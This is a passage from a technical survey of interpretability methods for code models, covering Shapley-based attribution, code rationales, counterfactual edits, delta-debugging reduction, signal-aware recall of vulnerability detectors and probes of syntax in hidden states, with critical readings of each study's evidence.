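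The paper is not entirely consistent, since it also says that prompts with more than 12 features were excluded because *exact* Shapley values would take too much computation. If the noise tests did use exact values, a low score would be stronger evidence that the inserted noise had little effect, because exact values also count its effect in smaller subsets of the features. But the reported average of seven altered prompts per explanation for code generation fits single deletions, since exact values for seven features would take 128 prompts.

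GPT-5-mini scored close to FeatureSHAP without running any altered prompts, because it could identify which sentence did not belong. So a method can pass this test by reading the prompt, without any information about the model it is supposed to explain. Vitale and colleagues make the same point about this baseline. The test also doesn't check whether the features that do matter are in the right order.

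FeatureSHAP was faster and less expensive than TokenSHAP, which needed about 142 altered prompts per explanation for code generation. With GPT-4.1-nano, an explanation took about 15 seconds and cost $0.002 with FeatureSHAP, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 with TokenSHAP. For summaries, FeatureSHAP took 1.5 to 3.4 seconds and TokenSHAP took 9 to 28. Most of the savings come from having fewer units, so any other method that deletes one unit at a time should save about as much.

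Finally, 37 people from the researchers' academic network rated six explanations. The paper calls them practitioners, but 18 were doctoral students, 8 were master's students and only 7 worked in industry. The median ratings for both faithfulness and usefulness were 4 out of 5. For "faithfulness", participants rated whether the most strongly highlighted parts were the most important ones. They could not see what the model depended on, so these ratings measure plausibility. They also saw no rival explanations, so it is hard to credit the ratings to FeatureSHAP in particular. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the rest.

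### Code rationales

Deletion starts from the full program and asks what the output would lose. One can also start from nothing and ask how little the model needs. Khati and colleagues call the answer a rationale: a small set of input tokens that is enough for the model to make the same prediction. (Finding the smallest *program* with the same label, or an edit that changes the label, is a related search with stricter rules about the result.)

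Checking all possible sets is again impossible, so they use a greedy search that earlier work had developed for ordinary text. The rationale starts empty. At each step, the search tries every remaining token and keeps the one that makes the predicted token most probable:

$$r^{(k+1)} = r^{(k)} \cup \arg\max_{j}\ P(w_t \mid w_{r^{(k)} \cup \{j\}})$$

Here $w_t$ is the predicted token and $r^{(k)}$ is the rationale after $k$ steps. The search ends when the model predicts $w_t$ from the rationale alone. In one example, the rationale for `else` consists of `Python`, `if`, `If`, a line break, `self`, `context` and `=`. A programmer would probably have chosen `if` and left out most of the others.

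The search may not find the smallest set. If two tokens help only in combination, neither stands out at first, and the search may add other tokens before it finds them. The search also handles repeated names differently from leave-one-out deletion. If any one of the four occurrences of `subtotal` is enough, leave-one-out scores all four zero, while the rationale includes one and omits the other three. Neither a zero score nor an omission means that an occurrence is irrelevant.

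Such tiny fragments resemble real programs even less than programs with a single deletion do. Khati and colleagues therefore first fine-tune the model on inputs with randomly missing tokens, so that it learns to make sensible predictions from fragments. This is the most thorough fix for off-distribution inputs, but the rationales then explain the fine-tuned model and may not hold for the original. The method also does not work for models that outsiders cannot fine-tune.

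They justify the greedy search partly by the number of model runs it needs, $t$ times $p$ for a rationale of $t$ tokens from an input of $p$, and call KernelSHAP infeasible at their scale. By their own formulas, though, the search on a 500-token input needs fewer runs than KernelSHAP's 3,048 only if the rationale has at most six tokens. The seven tokens found for `else` would take 3,479 runs. The search may still be faster because it runs the model on much shorter inputs.

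The study mainly looks for patterns across many programs. For its 110-million-parameter generator, it repeated the process 30 times on each of 400 prompts of four kinds, then sorted the tokens in the 12,000 results into the categories described earlier. Each repetition explains newly generated text, so the variation across the 30 runs doesn't show how stable the rationale for a fixed output is.

Categories such as loops and conditionals turned up far less often than punctuation and general structure. For prompts with a signature and part of a body, the mean counts per run were 261 for loops, 328 for conditionals and about 36,600 for punctuation. Khati and colleagues conclude that the model relies more on shallow syntactic cues than on program logic. But punctuation is also far more common in code. `sum_list` has eight tokens made of brackets and only one `for`. To support their conclusion,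 the counts would have to be compared with those for randomly chosen tokens from the same prompts, and exceed them. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

The largest category in the same counts is "errors", at about 180,000. It seems to hold text that the parser could not fit into the syntax tree. Truncated or faulty code would produce a lot of such text, which belongs to neither syntax nor logic.

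The paper also cites a drop in entropy to support its categories, but the entropy it reports after grouping, about 9.7 to 10 bits, is too high for the 30 categories it lists. A distribution over 30 categories can have at most about 4.9 bits, so the figures must refer to some finer division.

In a separate survey, also with 37 participants, people marked the tokens they thought were responsible for a prediction. For code completion, the tokens that appeared in both their choices and the rationales made up only 7.4 per cent of those that appeared in either. For test generation, with a different model of 400 million parameters, the overlap was 30.6 per cent. Eight of the ten examples were wrong predictions, for which there may be no sensible human reason, so a low overlap does not show that the rationales are unfaithful.

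## Counterfactual edits and minimal programs

Masking and gradient methods give every token a score. Two related methods, counterfactual search and program reduction, return an altered program instead. Counterfactual search looks for the smallest edit that changes the model's prediction. Program reduction deletes as much code as it can while the prediction stays the same.

### Searching for an edit that changes the prediction

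In *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, Cito, Murali and colleagues (2021) applied the first search to three BERT-like classifiers at Facebook that had been pre-trained on millions of code changes. The classifiers predicted whether a proposed change would slow the software down, whether its test plan should include a screenshot, and whether it might spread untrusted data through the program.

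The search starts with single tokens and works up to larger sets:

1. Blank out a token and let a masked language model propose substitutes that fit the surrounding code.
2. Run the classifier on each version. If the prediction changes, record the edit and do not enlarge it.
3. If no substitute works, keep the token as a candidate.
4. Take the most promising candidate, add one more token, blank out the whole set, and test new substitutes.

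When the search replaces an identifier, it uses the same substitute everywhere, because engineers in a preliminary study found partial renamings implausible and of little use. The search runs for a fixed number of rounds instead of stopping at the first success, so it can return many edits. It enlarges only one candidate per round, so it may run out of rounds before it reaches the smallest edit.

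The invented detector from the masking example gives `sum_list` a "buggy" score of 0.9, which falls to 0.1 without `+ 1`. The search swaps tokens one for one, so it cannot delete `+ 1`. Changing `1` to `0` or `+` to `*` would also repair the loop, but a masked model trained on ordinary code would seldom propose either, because programmers rarely write `len(xs) + 0` or `len(xs) * 1`. Restricting the search to natural-looking code can therefore make it miss the most informative edit. With the other invented detector, which relied on the name `subtotal`, the search could succeed in its first round by renaming the variable to `acc`.

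Three engineers and researchers at Facebook reviewed the edits offered as explanations for 30 predictions. They found 25 of the explanations useful and correctly judged whether the prediction was right in 26 cases. The percentages for each task are consistent with 20 predictions about speed and 10 about screenshots. Nobody judged the same predictions without an explanation, so the study does not show how much the edits helped.

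For the third task, Cito and colleagues compared the edits with reasons that experts had written down. They sampled 30 code changes and kept the 11 for which the search found an edit of five tokens or fewer. In 10 of these, at least one of the top five edits overlapped with the expert's reason by half or more. The test is lenient, since each case had up to five chances to match and two of the paper's authors judged the matches. It also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness, and the edits are faithful only in the narrow sense that they change the prediction.

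The paper compares its replacement search with a method that deletes tokens until the prediction changes. It reports that the replacement search won or tied in 10 of the 11 cases, and the deletion method in two. The deletion method found nothing in four cases, but the sample contained only changes for which the replacement search had already succeeded.

### Explanation or lack of robustness?

Let $M$ be the model, $G$ the correct label, $P$ the program and $\pi$ the edit. Cito and colleagues require three things of a counterfactual explanation:

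$$M(P) \neq M(\pi(P)), \qquad G(P) \neq G(\pi(P)), \qquad \pi(P) \sim \mathcal{D}$$

An edit counts as an explanation only if it changes both the prediction and the correct label, and the edited program looks like the training data $\mathcal{D}$. If the prediction changes but the correct label does not, the edit shows that the model is not robust. Changing `1` to `0` in `sum_list` would count because it removes the bug, but renaming `subtotal` to `acc` would not, because the function still crashes.

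They acknowledge that their algorithm cannot check the second condition, because it has no access to the correct label. They argue that this matters little if the model is accurate on natural code, since its prediction then nearly always matches the correct label. But a model that is accurate over all programs may be much less accurate on the few that the search picks out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector is right for 95 per cent of natural programs, and the search tries 175 natural variants of a buggy function, of which 5 remove the bug. If errors are spread evenly, about 5 changes of prediction are real repairs and 8 or 9 are mistakes, so almost two thirds of the edits that change the prediction would expose a lack of robustness.

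The assumption holds even less well for real vulnerability detectors. The detectors that Das and colleagues tested usually still labeled code "vulnerable" after a repair, and Rahman and colleagues flipped a correct prediction by renaming three variables.

One of Cito and colleagues' own examples also fails the second condition. They explain a warning about untrusted data by the variable name `content`, but renaming a variable consistently does not change where data flows. The edit is still useful, because a developer learns from it that the classifier relied on a name. The second condition separates good reasons for a prediction from bad ones, and a faithful explanation has to be able to report both.

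They also suggest treating an edit that makes no sense as a sign that the prediction is wrong, and the participants did use the edits this way. But such an edit only suggests that the model relied on irrelevant features, and the prediction may still be correct. For example, the invented detector's warning about `sum_list` is correct, but a developer who learns that the name `acc` would have prevented it may dismiss the warning and ship the bug.

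### Delta debugging

Program reduction borrows delta debugging from software testing. Zeller and Hildebrandt's algorithm cuts a long input that crashes a program down to a short one that still crashes it. Two groups independently adapted it to shorten a program while preserving a code model's prediction. Suneja, Zheng and colleagues did so in *Probing Model Signal-Awareness via Prediction-Preserving Input Minimization* (2020), and Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Through Program Simplification* (2021).

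The algorithm splits the program into $n$ parts, starting with two, and runs the model on each part alone. If one part keeps the prediction, the algorithm discards the rest and starts again on that part. Otherwise, it tries leaving out one part at a time. If the remaining code keeps the prediction, the algorithm continues with that code and reduces $n$ by one, but never below two. If no removal keeps the prediction, it doubles $n$, up to the number of units in the program. It stops when each part is a single unit and none can be removed without changing the prediction.

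Suppose a detector outputs "buggy" whenever a fragment of `sum_list` contains both line 3, with the wrong bound, and line 4, with `xs[i]`. This invented example uses lines as units and ignores whether fragments parse.

| Round | Lines left | Parts | Fragments tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–5 | 2 | 1–2; 3–5 | keep 3–5 |
| 2 | 3–5 | 2 | 3; 4–5 | none works, split further |
| 3 | 3–5 | 3 | 3; 4; 5; 4–5; 3 and 5; 3–4 | keep 3–4 |
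| 4 | 3–4 | 2 | 3; 4 | none works, stop |

The result is 1-minimal, meaning that it keeps the prediction but removing any single unit would change the prediction. The simplified pseudocode from Suneja and colleagues does not guarantee 1-minimality. It doubles the number of parts without a cap, so after round 2 it would have four parts for three lines and stop, even though line 5 could still be removed.

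A 1-minimal program may not be the smallest, because removing two units together may work where removing either alone fails. Grammar makes this common in code. If every reduced program must parse, neither `+` nor `1` can be deleted alone from `len(xs) + 1`. The reducer can delete both only if it tries a part that consists of exactly those two tokens, or of a larger removable piece that contains them. The bug may therefore survive the reduction because of Python's grammar, even if the detector's output does not depend on it.

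Later reducers avoid some of these problems. Hierarchical delta debugging, which *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits to Misherghi and Su, uses the structure of the grammar. *AutoDiDact* (2026) describes several newer tools, including Perses, which uses grammar rules to make deletions and replacements that keep the syntax valid. Others let a large language model propose changes, which adds model queries to every reduction.

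### Warnings that outlast the flaw

Suneja and colleagues reduced functions that detectors had correctly labelled vulnerable, then checked whether the flaw was still there. Every reduced program had to compile and contain no new flaw. The researchers trained three types of network as detectors on each of three datasets. s-bAbI contains artificial C programs with buffer overflows, Juliet contains artificial test cases for several kinds of flaw, and the third dataset comes from real projects on GitHub.

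Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that a detector finds. Their stricter measure, signal-aware recall, counts a function only if its reduced version still contains the original flaw:

$$\mathrm{SAR} = \frac{TP'}{TP' + FN' + FN}$$

Here $TP'$ counts the detected functions whose flaw remains after the reduction, $FN'$ those whose flaw disappears, and $FN$ the functions the detector missed from the start. The ranges below cover the three networks, and the last column can be calculated from the two before it.

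| Dataset | Tokens removed on average (%) | Recall | Signal-aware recall | Detections that keep the flaw (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s-bAbI | 41–43 | 95–100 | 58–63 | 61–63 |
| Juliet | 39 | 99–100 | 76–77 | 77 |
| GitHub | 44–46 | 55–70 | 46–61 | 84–87 |

More than 85 per cent of the samples shrank while the detectors still labelled them "vulnerable". The paper's abstract reports that recall fell from the high 90s to below 60, but only the results on s-bAbI come close to that. On real code, recall started much lower and fell by about nine points.

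If the reduced program no longer contains the flaw but the detector still labels it "buggy", that label is a false alarm. This is solid evidence that the label does not depend on the flaw alone, but it does not show that the detector did not use the flaw in the full function. If the wrong bound and the name `subtotal` were each enough to produce the label, the reduction could remove the bound and keep the name, even though the detector had used both in the full function.

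Surviving flaws are harder to interpret because more than half the tokens remain on average, so a flaw can survive by chance or because the code would not compile without it. For similar reasons, Suneja and colleagues call their measure an upper bound. Comparing their score with the score from random deletions that also leave valid code would show how much of it is due to chance.

Suneja, Zhuang and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Driven and SE-assisted AI Model Signal-Awareness Enhancement and Introspection*, then added reduced programs to the training data, each labelled by whether it still contained the flaw. This raised signal awareness by up to 4.8 times. The detectors may have learned to detect the flaw, but they were also trained on the kind of program that the test uses. Testing them on full-length functions with the flaw repaired would help separate these two explanations.

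### Small programs that keep the prediction

Rabin and colleagues did not require reduced programs to look natural, and they required them to parse only if the model could not run on code that didn't. Two of their models, Code2Vec and Code2Seq, predicted a Java method's name from its body. They used the other two, a recurrent network and a small transformer, to detect misused variables in Python.

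In one example, Code2Vec predicted the name `onCreate` for an Android method that set up a screen and called the parent class's `onCreate`. It still gave that name a probability of 0.79 after the method was reduced to `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}`. The reduced method had no trace of Android, so the model could produce the name by copying it from the call in the body.

On average, the search removed 61 to 62 per cent of the removable tokens for the naming models and 89 to 94 per cent for the variable models. It removed a similar share for wrong predictions (65 per cent) and correct ones (63 per cent), so a prediction that depends on little code is not especially likely to be wrong.

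The reduced programs shared 64 to 86 per cent of their tokens with an equally long list of the tokens ranked highest by attention. The transformer's 86 per cent overlap may mostly show that its attention favours variable names, because the search could not delete any occurrence of a variable and its reduced programs contained little else.

Reducing one program took about 106 seconds for Code2Vec, because the search had to parse each of the roughly 350 versions it tried and preprocess the valid ones for the model. For the variable models, which accept any sequence of tokens, it took three or four seconds. *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) puts the time for 10,000 functions at hundreds of hours, which fits the Code2Vec figure but not those for the faster models.

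### Sufficient, necessary and minimum

The code left in a reduced program is enough for the prediction, but the model may not need it. *WheaCha* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) demonstrates this with a method that a model correctly names `addItem`. The model predicts the same name from just one of the method's statements, which logs the text "Add item;". Deleting that statement from the full method barely changes the probabilities, because the rest of the method also leads to `addItem`.

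Wang and colleagues therefore look for the shortest part $w$ of the program that is both sufficient, so that $M(w) = M(P)$, and necessary, so that $M(P \setminus w) \neq M(P)$, where $P \setminus w$ is the program without $w$. They call this part the "wheat", which in the example is `mItems.add()`.

Delta debugging often fails to find the minimal fragment. It works well if adding code to a fragment that meets the conditions never makes it fail them, but this isn't guaranteed for neural networks. In the `addItem` example, the search got stuck on a fragment that still contained `size()`, `return` and `position`, because each further deletion changed the prediction, even when `mItems.add()` remained.

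Their own search tests single statements first, then pairs, then triples. Within the smallest statements that work, it deletes expressions or replaces them with names the model has never seen. Across four models, including CodeBERT, the results averaged 6 to 10 tokens, compared with 10 to 17 for delta debugging. Roughly half to three quarters of the search's results consisted only of bare identifiers.

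Fragments this short are off-distribution, so Wang and colleagues retrained the models with similar fragments and repeated the search. The search found the same wheat for 92 to 97 per cent of programs, while Rabin and colleagues' method found the same tokens for only 38 to 46 per cent. The retraining itself makes the wheat somewhat more likely to stay the same, because a fragment kept its original program's label if two people accepted it, which teaches the model that the fragment is sufficient for that label. But this would not by itself keep the fragment necessary for the label in a full program.

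They then checked whether the tokens that other methods ranked highest included the *whole* wheat. The table gives the percentage of programs for which they did, using one model, a graph network that predicts method names. The last row is an estimate for a random ranking and a wheat of eight tokens, which is close to the average wheat size for this model.

| Ranking | Top 10% of tokens | Top 50% | Top 90% |
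|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 41 | 51 | 60 |
| SHAP | 6 | 12 | 61 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 10 | 26 |
| Random (estimate) | 0 | 0.4 | 43 |

Attention did best by a wide margin at 10 and 50 per cent, which is surprising given the criticism it has received, but SHAP matched it at 90 per cent. Integrated gradients beat the random estimate at 10 and 50 per cent but fell below it at 90, so it often placed at least one wheat token in the bottom tenth. This may be because the ranking kept the scores' signs, which would put tokens that counted strongly against the prediction last.

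The criterion is strict, because missing one token out of eight counts as a failure. Wang and colleagues expected disagreement, since SHAP and integrated gradients do not search for a smallest sufficient and necessary set. The result shows that the methods are not interchangeable, but not that the wheat is the correct explanation and the scores are wrong.

### More than one minimal answer

Suppose the name-based detector outputs "buggy" whenever `subtotal` occurs at least twice (an invented rule). Delta debugging on lines, with the same splits as before, ends with line 4 because it contains the name twice. A search that tries to delete the longest lines first removes lines 3, 4 and 1, and ends with lines 2 and 5:

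```python
subtotal = 0
return subtotal
```

Both results are 1-minimal, but the detector is not responding to the addition in the first or to the return of an unchanged zero in the second, as a reader might infer.

Requiring the set to be necessary as well as sufficient does not make it unique. Two occurrences of `subtotal` are sufficient, but removing them leaves two others, so the prediction does not change. The smallest sets that are both sufficient and necessary contain three of the four occurrences, and there are four such sets.

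The minimal program also depends on whether the reduction deletes syntax-tree nodes or characters. In one of Rabin and colleagues' examples, Code2Vec predicted the name `main`. Deleting nodes left `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests that the prediction relied on the signature, whereas deleting characters left a fragment with a call to `Main`, which suggests that it relied on a name in the body.

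Counterfactual edits have the same problem. The search returned between 1 and 124 edits for each of the 11 code changes in Cito and colleagues' comparison. *Graph Neural Networks for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) notes that greedy search does not guarantee a minimal edit, and instead learns which edges to remove from the program's graph. This makes the search faster, but a graph without one of its data-flow edges may not correspond to any program a developer could write.

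It helps to repeat the search with different orders and units, then report which tokens appear in every answer and which are interchangeable. If no token appears in every answer, as with `subtotal`, the explanation is the shared name rather than any single occurrence of it.

### Edits that preserve behaviour

Deleting `+ 1` from `sum_list` fixes the bug and also removes a visible pattern. A drop in the score could be due to either. More edits can separate them, as in this table with two invented detectors:

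| Bound and list access | Crashes? | Contains `+ 1`? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `range(len(xs) + 1)`, `xs[i]` | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| `range(len(xs))`, `xs[i]` | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| `range(1 + len(xs))`, `xs[i]` | yes | no | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| `range(1, len(xs) + 1)`, `xs[i - 1]` | no | yes | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The first two rows cannot distinguish the detectors. The third changes the code's text but not its behaviour, and shows that detector B depends on the pattern `+ 1`. The fourth fixes the bug but keeps the pattern, and B still flags the code.

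*SV-TrustEval-C* (2025), a benchmark for language models on security flaws, includes safe edits, edits that introduce a flaw, and edits that keep the code free of flaws but damage its function. Deleting the whole loop from `sum_list` is close to the third kind.

Most recent work uses edits that preserve the program's behaviour. *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (2025) applied up to 16 such edits to 2,732 C functions, and the predictions of two older detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, changed in 49 per cent of cases. Predictions made by independent coin tosses would change about as often, so the figure may reflect how unstable these two detectors are more than the strength of any particular cue.

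Edits that preserve behaviour affect large language models too. *Beyond True or False* (2026) scored the models' reasoning about vulnerabilities as well as their verdicts. The edits lowered the F1 score for reasoning by 26.7 per cent with a basic prompt, and by 14.5 per cent with a prompt that used CWE, a catalogue of known types of weakness. The paper concludes that any such drop directly indicates over-reliance on irrelevant syntax, which is too strong because an edit can also distract a model or make the code harder to follow. The paper also reports a model that explicitly recognised the inserted changes.

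Renaming can change a program's behaviour. For example, if another file calls `sum_list(xs=[1, 2])`, renaming the parameter `xs` breaks that call. Shen and colleagues therefore rename only names defined within the snippet, exclude cases where a name affects how the program runs, and check that the syntax tree is otherwise identical. They also tried to reduce the models' dependence on names through prompts and fine-tuning, but a gap between naming conditions remained.

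It is sometimes reasonable for a model to depend on names. *When Names Disappear* (2025) describes a language model that summarised a program's purpose when the program had its original names, but described it line by line after the names were obscured. A name can even determine whether code has a bug. A function that sums every item in a list except the last is wrong if it is called `sum_list`, but right if it is called `sum_all_but_last`. Renaming is therefore a fair test of a detector on crashes and memory errors, which do not depend on the programmer's intent, but not on every logic error.

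## Probes for program structure

A probe is a separate decoder fitted to a model's hidden states. It can test whether a detector's hidden states reflect that `xs[i]` lies inside the loop. Renaming `subtotal` cannot test this, though it can show that the detector's output depends on the name. Most probes for code test for the syntax tree or the data-flow graph.

### Fitting a decoder to a frozen model

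To build a probe, a researcher freezes the model so that its parameters cannot adapt to the new task, runs it on many programs, and stores the hidden states from one layer. A parser supplies a label for each state, such as the type of syntax-tree node that the token belongs to. In `sum_list`, the state at `for` would be labeled "for statement" and the state at `+` would be labeled "binary operation". The researcher then fits a decoder to predict the labels from the states and tests it on programs that were not used for fitting. Repeating this for every layer shows where the labels are easiest to predict.

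The decoder is often a linear classifier, which learns one weight vector $w_k$ and one number $b_k$ per label and picks the label with the highest score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k\ (w_k \cdot h + b_k)$$

The probe is deliberately small because a large network could learn to parse the program on its own, and its success would then reveal little about the code model.

In *What do pre-trained code models know about code?*, Karmakar and Robbes (2021) trained linear classifiers on the internal representations of four models, using 10,000 Java examples per task. They used BERT, which had been trained only on English, as a baseline. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

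| Task | Chance | BERT | CodeBERT | CodeBERTa | GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node type (20 labels) | 5 | 89.90 | 89.45 | 92.55 | 85.50 |
| Number of independent paths through the code | 10 | 42.65 | 41.40 | 40.80 | 46.70 |
| Length of the code (5 classes) | 20 | 76.05 | 68.15 | 70.35 | 71.10 |
| Invalid type names | 50 | 86.85 | 93.85 | 90.10 | 97.20 |

CodeBERT reaches 89 per cent accuracy on node types, but BERT does equally well, so the score is weak evidence that CodeBERT encodes syntax. *INSPECT* (2023) tested eight code models on 15 tasks and also found BERT competitive on some of them. Karmakar and Robbes suspect that the code models encoded less than expected. They class the invalid-type task as semantic, but its invalid types are names like `int` with two letters swapped, so it is closer to a test of spelling.

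### Token identity and control tasks

A simpler possible explanation for BERT's result on node types is that the probe identifies each token and memorises its most common label. A probe can score well this way because a token's text often nearly determines its label, and a hidden state usually retains much information about its own token. In Java, for example, `while` belongs to a loop and `{` opens a block or something similar.

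Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In a control task, every distinct token gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. For example, every `(` might get label 7 and every `for` label 3. These labels carry no information about syntax, but they stay the same in new programs, so a probe that memorises them will still do well on the test set.

In a hypothetical example, a probe reaches 90 per cent accuracy on the real node types and 85 per cent on the random labels. The 90 per cent is little evidence that the model encodes syntax, because the probe learns arbitrary labels almost as well. A probe with 80 per cent on real labels and 30 per cent on random ones would be better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

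A baseline that sees only the token is a simpler safeguard. *Probing Pretrained Models of Source Codes* (Troshin and Chirkova, 2022) uses one in a task where the probe predicts a token's path from the root of the tree, such as "first child, second child, first child". The baseline always predicts the most common path for that token. The pre-trained models beat the simple baselines in all eight tasks, and the probe on CodeT5's encoder got 1.3 per cent of the paths wrong.

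One of their tasks makes token identity mostly unhelpful to the probe. They insert a statement that prints a variable somewhere after its declaration, and the probe must predict whether the variable is still in scope there. The same name can be valid inside a block and undeclared just after it, so the name alone does not determine the answer. The probe on CodeT5's encoder was wrong in 1.4 per cent of cases.

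Results were much weaker for program behaviour. The probes barely beat a classifier that only counted tokens at telling accepted from rejected solutions to a programming problem. Troshin and Chirkova conclude that the models lack deeper semantic understanding. But this task used only 934 programs, all for one problem, which is a small sample for fitting a classifier to vectors with hundreds of entries.

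Near-duplicate programs cause another kind of leak. Developers copy code, so a dataset may contain both `sum_list` and a `sum_items` with the same body. If a random split puts one in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe can reuse what it memorised. A control task with random labels does not reliably expose this, because it replaces the real labels that the duplicates share. The remedy is to remove near-duplicates or keep each project on one side of the split.

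### Tree distance as squared distance

Predicting one label per token does not test whether a whole tree is present. Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, developed in 2019 for English, tests whether distances between hidden states match distances in the tree. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) gives its formula as

$$d_B(u,v) = \lVert B(h_u - h_v) \rVert_2^2$$

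Here $h_u$ and $h_v$ are the hidden states of two words at the same layer. The matrix $B$ projects them into a smaller space, often with 64 dimensions. Fitting adjusts $B$ to bring the squared distance $d_B(u,v)$ as close as possible to the number of edges between the two words in the tree.

The square matters, as a small example shows. In the syntax tree for `range(len(xs) + 1)` given earlier, `len` and `xs` are two edges apart, and each is three edges from `1`. These invented projected vectors reproduce the distances exactly:

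| Token | Projected vector |
|---|---|
| `len` | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| `xs` | (0, 1, 1, 0) |
| `1` | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

Each coordinate stands for one edge. The vectors for `len` and `xs` differ by 1 in two coordinates, so their squared distance is 2. The vectors for `len` and `1` differ by 1 in three coordinates, so their squared distance is 3. Without squaring, the distances would be about 1.41 and 1.73, which aren't edge counts.

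*Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) describes how to recover a tree by taking the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. This works for linguists' dependency trees, where every node is a word. In a program's syntax tree, the node for a call or a loop has no token of its own, so a tree that links only tokens leaves it out. Ma and colleagues also doubt that a syntactic distance designed for natural language suits code.

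### How AST-Probe recovers a whole tree

Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado (2022), in *AST-Probe*, adapted the approach to recover the inner nodes and their labels as well. Their method first turns the syntax tree into a binary tree, in which every inner node has two children. A node with three children gets an extra node, written ∅, to group two of them. For `len(xs) + 1`, leaving out the brackets, this gives:

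```
binary operation (height 2)
├─ call (height 1)
│  ├─ len
│  └─ xs
└─ ∅ (height 1)
   ├─ +
   └─ 1
```

Three lists, $d$, $c$ and $u$, then describe the tree. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, $d$ holds the height of the lowest node that covers both, and $c$ holds that node's label. Here $d = (1, 2, 1)$ and $c = (\text{call}, \text{binary operation}, ∅)$. The list $u$ holds labels for tokens that form a node by themselves, such as a lone `break` statement, and is empty here.

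The tree can also be rebuilt from $d$. The largest number in $d$ is between `xs` and `+`, so the tree splits there first, into `len xs` and `+ 1`. The same rule then splits each part. Only the order of the heights matters, so predictions of 0.8, 1.9 and 1.1 would give the same tree.

To predict the lists, the probe projects each hidden state with a matrix $B$ and computes

$$\hat{d}_i = \lVert B h_{i-1} - B h_i \rVert_2^2$$

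for neighbouring tokens. For the labels in $c$, it compares the difference $Bh_{i-1} - Bh_i$ with one learned vector per label and picks the best match. For $u$, it does the same with $Bh_i$ alone. Training pushes the rows of $B$ to have length 1 and stand perpendicular to each other. The projection can therefore select a subspace of the hidden states, but it cannot stretch some directions and shrink others.

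Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado fitted the probe on 20,000 programs per language, projecting 768-dimensional states down to 128 dimensions. A predicted node counts as correct only if its label, first token and last token all match the real tree. The table gives F1 scores, with the best layer in brackets.

| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT's input vectors only | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
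| CodeBERT with random layers | 0.37 (10) | 0.36 (11) | 0.47 (11) |
| RoBERTa (English text) | 0.68 (5) | 0.66 (8) | 0.77 (5) |
| CodeBERTa | 0.67 (4) | 0.65 (5) | 0.78 (4) |
| CodeT5 | 0.70 (7) | 0.67 (6) | 0.78 (8) |
| CodeBERT | 0.75 (5) | 0.72 (5) | 0.81 (5) |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.75 (4) | 0.72 (4) | 0.82 (5) |

The baselines in the top two rows make this stronger evidence than the accuracy on node types. The input vectors, which encode each token's identity and position but no context, give an F1 of 0.36 for Python, and layers with random parameters add almost nothing. The rise to 0.75 therefore depends on how the trained layers use context.

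However, much of that ability does not come from training on code. RoBERTa, which was trained on English text, achieves over 80 per cent of GraphCodeBERT's gain over the input vectors in Python. Pairing up brackets and keeping track of nearby words, which help with English, may also help recover much of a syntax tree.

The scores peaked in the middle layers, in line with Troshin and Chirkova, who mostly found syntax easiest to decode in layers 4 to 10. CodeBERTa has only six layers, so its peak at layer 4 or 5 is fairly late.

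Hernández López and Sánchez Cuadrado also varied the size of the projection. F1 was highest with 64 to 128 dimensions and fell with more, so they conclude that the models store syntax in 8 to 17 per cent of the space. But the fall partly reflects the design of the probe. With all 768 dimensions, $B$ can only rotate the states, so every difference between two tokens counts towards their distance, whether or not it concerns syntax. A probe that could shrink the irrelevant directions might not get worse, so the estimate holds only for this kind of probe.

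### Clusters in place of a classifier

Anand and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion with DirectProbe, a method that Zhou and Srikumar published in 2021. DirectProbe groups labelled hidden states into clusters, without training a classifier, so that each cluster contains a single label and the regions spanned by clusters with different labels do not overlap. New examples get the label of the nearest cluster. The property counts as linearly encoded if one cluster per label is enough, and Anand and colleagues take the encoding to be non-linear if a label needs several.

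In their main test, they paired a Python keyword such as `if` or `def` with another token, subtracted one hidden state from the other, and used the distance in the syntax tree as the label. They sampled 1,300 pairs for each distance from 2 to 6, so guessing would be right 20 per cent of the time. These are the accuracies for GraphCodeBERT, which has 12 layers:

| Keyword paired with | Layer | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Clusters |
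|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| any token | 12 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 9 |
| any token | 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 11 |
| an identifier | 12 | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 7 |
| an identifier | 5 | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 5 |

The distance often reflects an identifier's role. A function's name is at distance 2 from `def`, its parameters at 3 and parameters with default values at 4. The variable `a` is closer to `if` in `if a:` than in `if a == b:`. Anand and colleagues infer from the low accuracies that the hidden states do not encode enough to tell such structures apart. Larger models did worse. For the 3.7-billion-parameter CodeGen, accuracy on pairs with any token was 0.61 at distance 2 and 0.48 at distance 6.

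These scores are low for a parser, but even 0.49 is well above chance, so this method can recover some of the information from the states. Anand and colleagues describe dividing the pairs, not the programs, between training and test sets, so pairs that share the same `if` could appear in both. A split that prevented this would probably lower the models' accuracy.

The case for non-linear encoding is weaker. Anand and colleagues report significantly more clusters than labels across all models, usually twice as many, but their tables include exceptions, such as the five clusters for five distances in the last row above. In the data-flow task, CodeBERT's last layer needed four clusters for three labels, but one of the four contained a single pair out of 3,600, so the extra cluster is poor evidence about how the model encodes data flow.

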